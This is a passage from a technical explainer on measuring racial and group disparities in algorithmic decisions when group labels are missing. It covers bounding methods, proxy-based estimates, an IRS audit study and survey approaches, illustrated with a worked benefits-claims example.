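More informative proxies narrow the range. In the previous section, the auditor divided each neighbourhood's claims by whether the surname was more common in group B. If the auditor applies the limits to each of those four sets and adds up the results, group B has between 248 and 500 flags. The gap then lies between −0.4 and +50 points, so the surnames alone nearly rule out a gap that favours group B. The upper end does not move, because each set still contains enough group B claims to account for all of its flags. BIRDiE's assumption that surnames do not otherwise affect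 flags reduces this range to a single figure, 24.4 points, without any further data.

### Mortgages and blood thinners

Kallus and colleagues tested their bounds on two sets of real records that include race, so they could check the results. The first was the public file of US mortgage applications. They took 14,903 applications from 2011 and 2012 by white, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes up to $100,000, and hid the applicants' race. They used the full file of such applications as the second dataset. Because the file contains neither surnames nor defaults, they used county and income as proxies and studied only the selection rate gap, here the difference in approval rates.

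All the ranges contained the true gap, but all were wide and included zero. County predicted race better than income did, and using both was hardly better than using county alone. None of the proxies was a good predictor of whether a lender would approve the loan. Kallus and colleagues observe that uncertainty about identification, which more data cannot reduce, generally outweighed sampling error.

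They then added a *smoothness* assumption: among applicants who received the same decision, the chance of belonging to a given racial group changes only gradually with income. With income as the proxy, this narrowed the range enough to show that lenders approved white applicants either more often than Black applicants or about equally often. The range was still too wide to determine the size of that gap, or even the direction of the gap between white and Asian applicants. They had also used the strictest smoothness assumption consistent with the data, and a milder one would have narrowed the range less.

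The second study, of patients taking warfarin, had much better proxies for race. Kallus and colleagues used variants of two genes, the patient's other medicines, or both. Warfarin is a common blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly from patient to patient. The data covered 4,891 white, Black and Asian patients whose correct dose doctors had established by adjusting it over several weeks. Kallus and colleagues built a tool that recommends either a high dose, above 35 mg a week, or a low one. The true positive rate is the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the tool recommended one.

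| Comparison of true positive rates | Genes only | Medicines only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian patients and all others | Lower for Asian patients | Not reported as settled | Lower for Asian patients |
| Black patients and all others | Unclear | Unclear | Higher for Black patients |
| White and Black patients | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The genes work well as proxies because they are strongly related to both race and the correct dose. The limits max(0, g + r − 1) and min(g, r) are close together whenever either share is near 0 or 1, so a proxy that predicts the decisions and outcomes can narrow the range even if it is only weakly related to race. Few audits will have a proxy as informative as these genes, and a benefits agency that had one would face serious privacy objections to using it.

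With more than two groups, an auditor should read the ranges together, because some combinations of gaps are impossible even though each gap is possible by itself. For example, if most of the flags in a neighbourhood fell on one group, fewer are left for the others. Kallus and colleagues compute the region of possible combinations. When proxies are so detailed that only a few people share each value, they also estimate the group and decision probabilities with statistical models, and add correction terms so that small errors in those models have little effect on the bounds.

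### When the weighted and linear estimates enclose the truth

An auditor can bound the gap much more tightly by assuming something about how the tool treats people in the same neighbourhood. If the groups' false positive rates differ by at most 10 points within each neighbourhood, the gap must lie between 11.6 and 24.4 points. If the auditor assumes only that the tool never flags group B less often than group A in the same neighbourhood, the gap must lie between 18 and 50 points.

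The limits of 18 and 50 are also the weighted and linear estimates from the previous section. Elzayn and colleagues proved that these estimates enclose the true gap when the two covariances in their bias formulas have the same sign. The first covariance is between flags and group among people with the same proxy probability, and the second is between flags and the proxy probability within each group. If both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the linear estimate too high, as in the version of the claims tool with a true gap of 24.4 points. If both are negative, the reverse holds.

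The two estimates do not enclose the true gap when the covariances have different signs. Suppose the tool flags group B 10 points less often than group A within each neighbourhood. In North it flags 2% of group B and 12% of group A, and in South 38% and 48%. The first covariance is now −0.016, while the second is still positive. The neighbourhood totals are unchanged, so the estimates are still 18 and 50 points, but the true gap is 11.6 points, below both.

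Any conclusion about the direction of the gap also depends on the covariance condition. The weighted estimate equals the linear one multiplied by Var(b)/[b̄(1 − b̄)], where b is the proxy probability and b̄ its average. In the example, this gives 50 × 0.09/0.25 = 18. The multiplier is never negative, so apart from sampling error the two estimates cannot have opposite signs. An auditor who reports that the whole range is above zero therefore has to show that the condition holds.

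For this, Elzayn and colleagues use a small subset of people whose group is on record. The auditor calculates both covariances in the subset and the two estimates on the full data. The subset cannot be too small. With 300 error-free claims from people whose group is known, split evenly between North and South, the 10-point difference between neighbours would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so its sign would be uncertain.

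#### The test on voter files

Elzayn and colleagues tested the theorem on voter files from six southern states that record race. For each state they trained a model to predict who voted in 2016 and applied it to 150,000 voters. They inferred racial probabilities for all of these voters from names and addresses, and used recorded race for only 1,500 of them.

They estimated ranges for the gaps in selection rate, false positive rate and true positive rate. After allowing for sampling error, every range contained the true gap. The bounds of Kallus and colleagues ran from about −50 to +50 percentage points. The new ranges were on average 3.8 times narrower, and at most 5.5 times. They almost always showed the direction of the gap, and the exceptions were due to sampling error.

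On the COMPAS data, with race known for 613 of 1,226 defendants, the new ranges were 1.7 times narrower on average. The race probabilities came from a program that predicts race from names with 73% accuracy.

The comparison with Kallus and colleagues is somewhat unfair, because their bounds are meant for auditors who never see race and decisions together. A harder test would have been a comparison with estimates from the 1,500 labelled voters alone. If 22% of them were Black, as in North Carolina's file, they would give the selection rate gap to within about 6 points at worst, without any condition on covariances. When Elzayn and colleagues repeated the test with a different type of model, their ranges stayed within 5 points of the true gap. The unlabelled voters may therefore have added little for selection rates. They probably help more with error rates, which are calculated from only some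 of the labelled voters.

The theorem also requires correct proxy probabilities. The voter-file probabilities tended to be too high for Black voters, though not by enough to invalidate the results. Larger errors could push the true gap outside the range. To correct the probabilities, the auditor can regress actual membership on the proxy probability in the labelled subset and replace each probability with the regression's prediction. For a false positive rate gap, the regression should use only error-free claims. This correction fixes the formula for the linear estimate, but the weighted estimate can still have an additional error that the auditor has to estimate separately.

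One version of the older bounds treats the race probabilities as exact. When Elzayn and colleagues applied it to selection rates, its ranges rarely contained the true gap, possibly because of errors in the probabilities.

A designer can use the same theorem to train a model so that both covariances have the required sign and the linear estimate stays below a target. In tests on Florida voters, models trained this way met the target gap in all 12 experiments, while models trained to be fair on the labelled voters alone never did. Meeting the target sometimes reduced accuracy.

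### Racial disparities in US tax audits

The most important application so far is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, which found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The lower figure is the weighted estimate and the higher is the linear estimate. Elzayn and colleagues inferred race probabilities and also matched a subset of taxpayers to voter registration records that state their race, which let them check the covariance condition.

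Even the lower figure is a large disparity, so the conclusion is the same wherever the true value falls in the range, provided the condition holds for taxpayers in general. People who register to vote may differ from those who do not, and a matched subset cannot reveal a violation of the condition that occurs only among the unregistered.

An audit rate is a selection rate, so the ratio alone does not show whether Black taxpayers underreport more tax. Ordinary audits do not show this either, because the IRS chooses whom to audit, which again creates selective labels. But the IRS also audits some returns at random for research, and these audits measure underreporting whether or not a return looks suspicious.

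The researchers used the random audits to simulate different ways of choosing returns. They focused on people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low incomes, because most of the disparity arose among them. If the IRS had picked the returns with the most underreported tax, it would not have audited Black claimants at a higher rate than others. Black claimants' audit rate tended to rise when the researchers instead chose returns to avoid audits that find nothing to correct, or to find wrongly claimed credits rather than all underreported tax.

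Differences in underreporting therefore do not explain the disparity if the aim is to recover the most money, but they may explain part of it if the aim is to find as many faulty returns as possible, however small the error. An auditor of the claims tool faces a similar choice, since a tool trained to find any error may select different people from one trained to find large overpayments.

### Counting groups without classifying people

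*Quantification* is a branch of machine learning that estimates how many members of a set belong to a class without trying to classify each one correctly. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2023) applies it to audits by estimating a group's share of the people who received each decision and calculating the gap from those shares. One advantage is that methods designed to estimate totals need not be able to infer an individual's race accurately.

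A simple method corrects a count for the classifier's average mistakes. Suppose a classifier labels everyone in South as group B. It is right about 80% of group B's error-free claimants and wrongly labels 20% of group A's. Among the 500 flagged claims, 400 have the label B, or 80%. The corrected share is

(80% − 20%) / (80% − 20%) = 100%

The correction attributes every flag to group B, so the gap comes out at 50 points. This matches the linear estimate because both methods assume that, within each group, flagged claimants are as likely to live in South as everyone else.

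In the version of the tool with a gap of 24.4 points, that assumption is false. About 90.3% of group B's flagged claims and 50% of group A's come from South. With those figures, the corrected share is (80 − 50)/(90.3 − 50), or 74.4%, which gives the right gap. But the auditor can learn those two percentages only from records that contain both group membership and decisions, or by running the tool on people whose group is known, so quantification can make good use of such data but cannot replace it.

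*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) returns to the case of two separate datasets. In its example, a bank knows applicants' savings and occupation, and a census gives occupation and ethnicity. The bank can run its own model for every combination of savings and occupation, so the unknown is how savings vary with ethnicity within each occupation. The method lists many possible relationships that fit both datasets, calculates the selection rate gap for each, and reports the lowest, highest and average gap.

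They simulated 25,000 audits with three yes-or-no variables, including many in which the two datasets came from somewhat different populations. Every range contained the true gap. The average of the possible gaps was off by only 0.2 points on average across the simulations, but its errors in individual audits had a standard deviation of about 15 points. For the claims in North and South, the middle of the range is 20 points, which would be a good estimate for two versions of the tool but 30 points too low for the third. The method also becomes rapidly harder to compute as the number of variables grows, so it is not ready for a tool with dozens of inputs.

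When an agency has only some group labels, it helps to know whether the missing ones affect the audit's conclusions. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, proposes publishing a baseline next to each rate. One baseline comes from hiding group labels, and another from repeating the audit with a different random seed. In tests on US census survey data, hiding some of the labels changed the choice of fairness correction less than rerunning the audit with a new seed did. An auditor who saw only the first change might have blamed the missing labels for a change due to chance. However, Tomar's tests concern the choice between corrections, which can be stable even when the measured gap is inaccurate.

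### Asking a few hundred people

All these methods are meant to avoid asking people for their group, but asking is sometimes easier than it looks. In the version of the claims tool with false positive rates of 12.8% and 37.2%, about 530 error-free claimants known to belong to each group are enough to measure the gap to within 5 points. That gives an interval of about 19 to 29 points, compared with 18 to 50 from the weighted and linear estimates. The same 1,060 people would barely be enough to establish the sign of the first covariance, so an auditor who has data on them has little reason to use the theorem.

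Combining a survey with the known totals requires even fewer answers. In North and South, the only missing number is how many of the 500 flags fell on group B, so the auditor needs to survey only a random sample of the flagged claimants. Each group has half of the error-free claims and the tool flags a quarter of all error-free claims, so the gap equals group B's share of the flags minus 50%. With a true share of 74.4%, about 290 answers would measure the gap to within 5 points, provided the agency has enough claims to know its flag rates precisely and the group totals for error-free claims are right.

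The survey's weak point is non-response. If half of group A's flagged claimants answer but only a quarter of group B's, as in the earlier survey example, group B's share of the answers falls to 59% and the estimated gap to 9 points. The auditor can bound the gap as with the missing counts, by assuming first that all non-respondents belong to group A and then that they all belong to group B. If 90% of the sample answered and 74.4% of the answers came from group B, the gap would lie between 17 and 27 points before allowing for sampling error. If only half answered, it could lie anywhere from −13 to +37 points, and the survey would do little more than lower the top of the original range.
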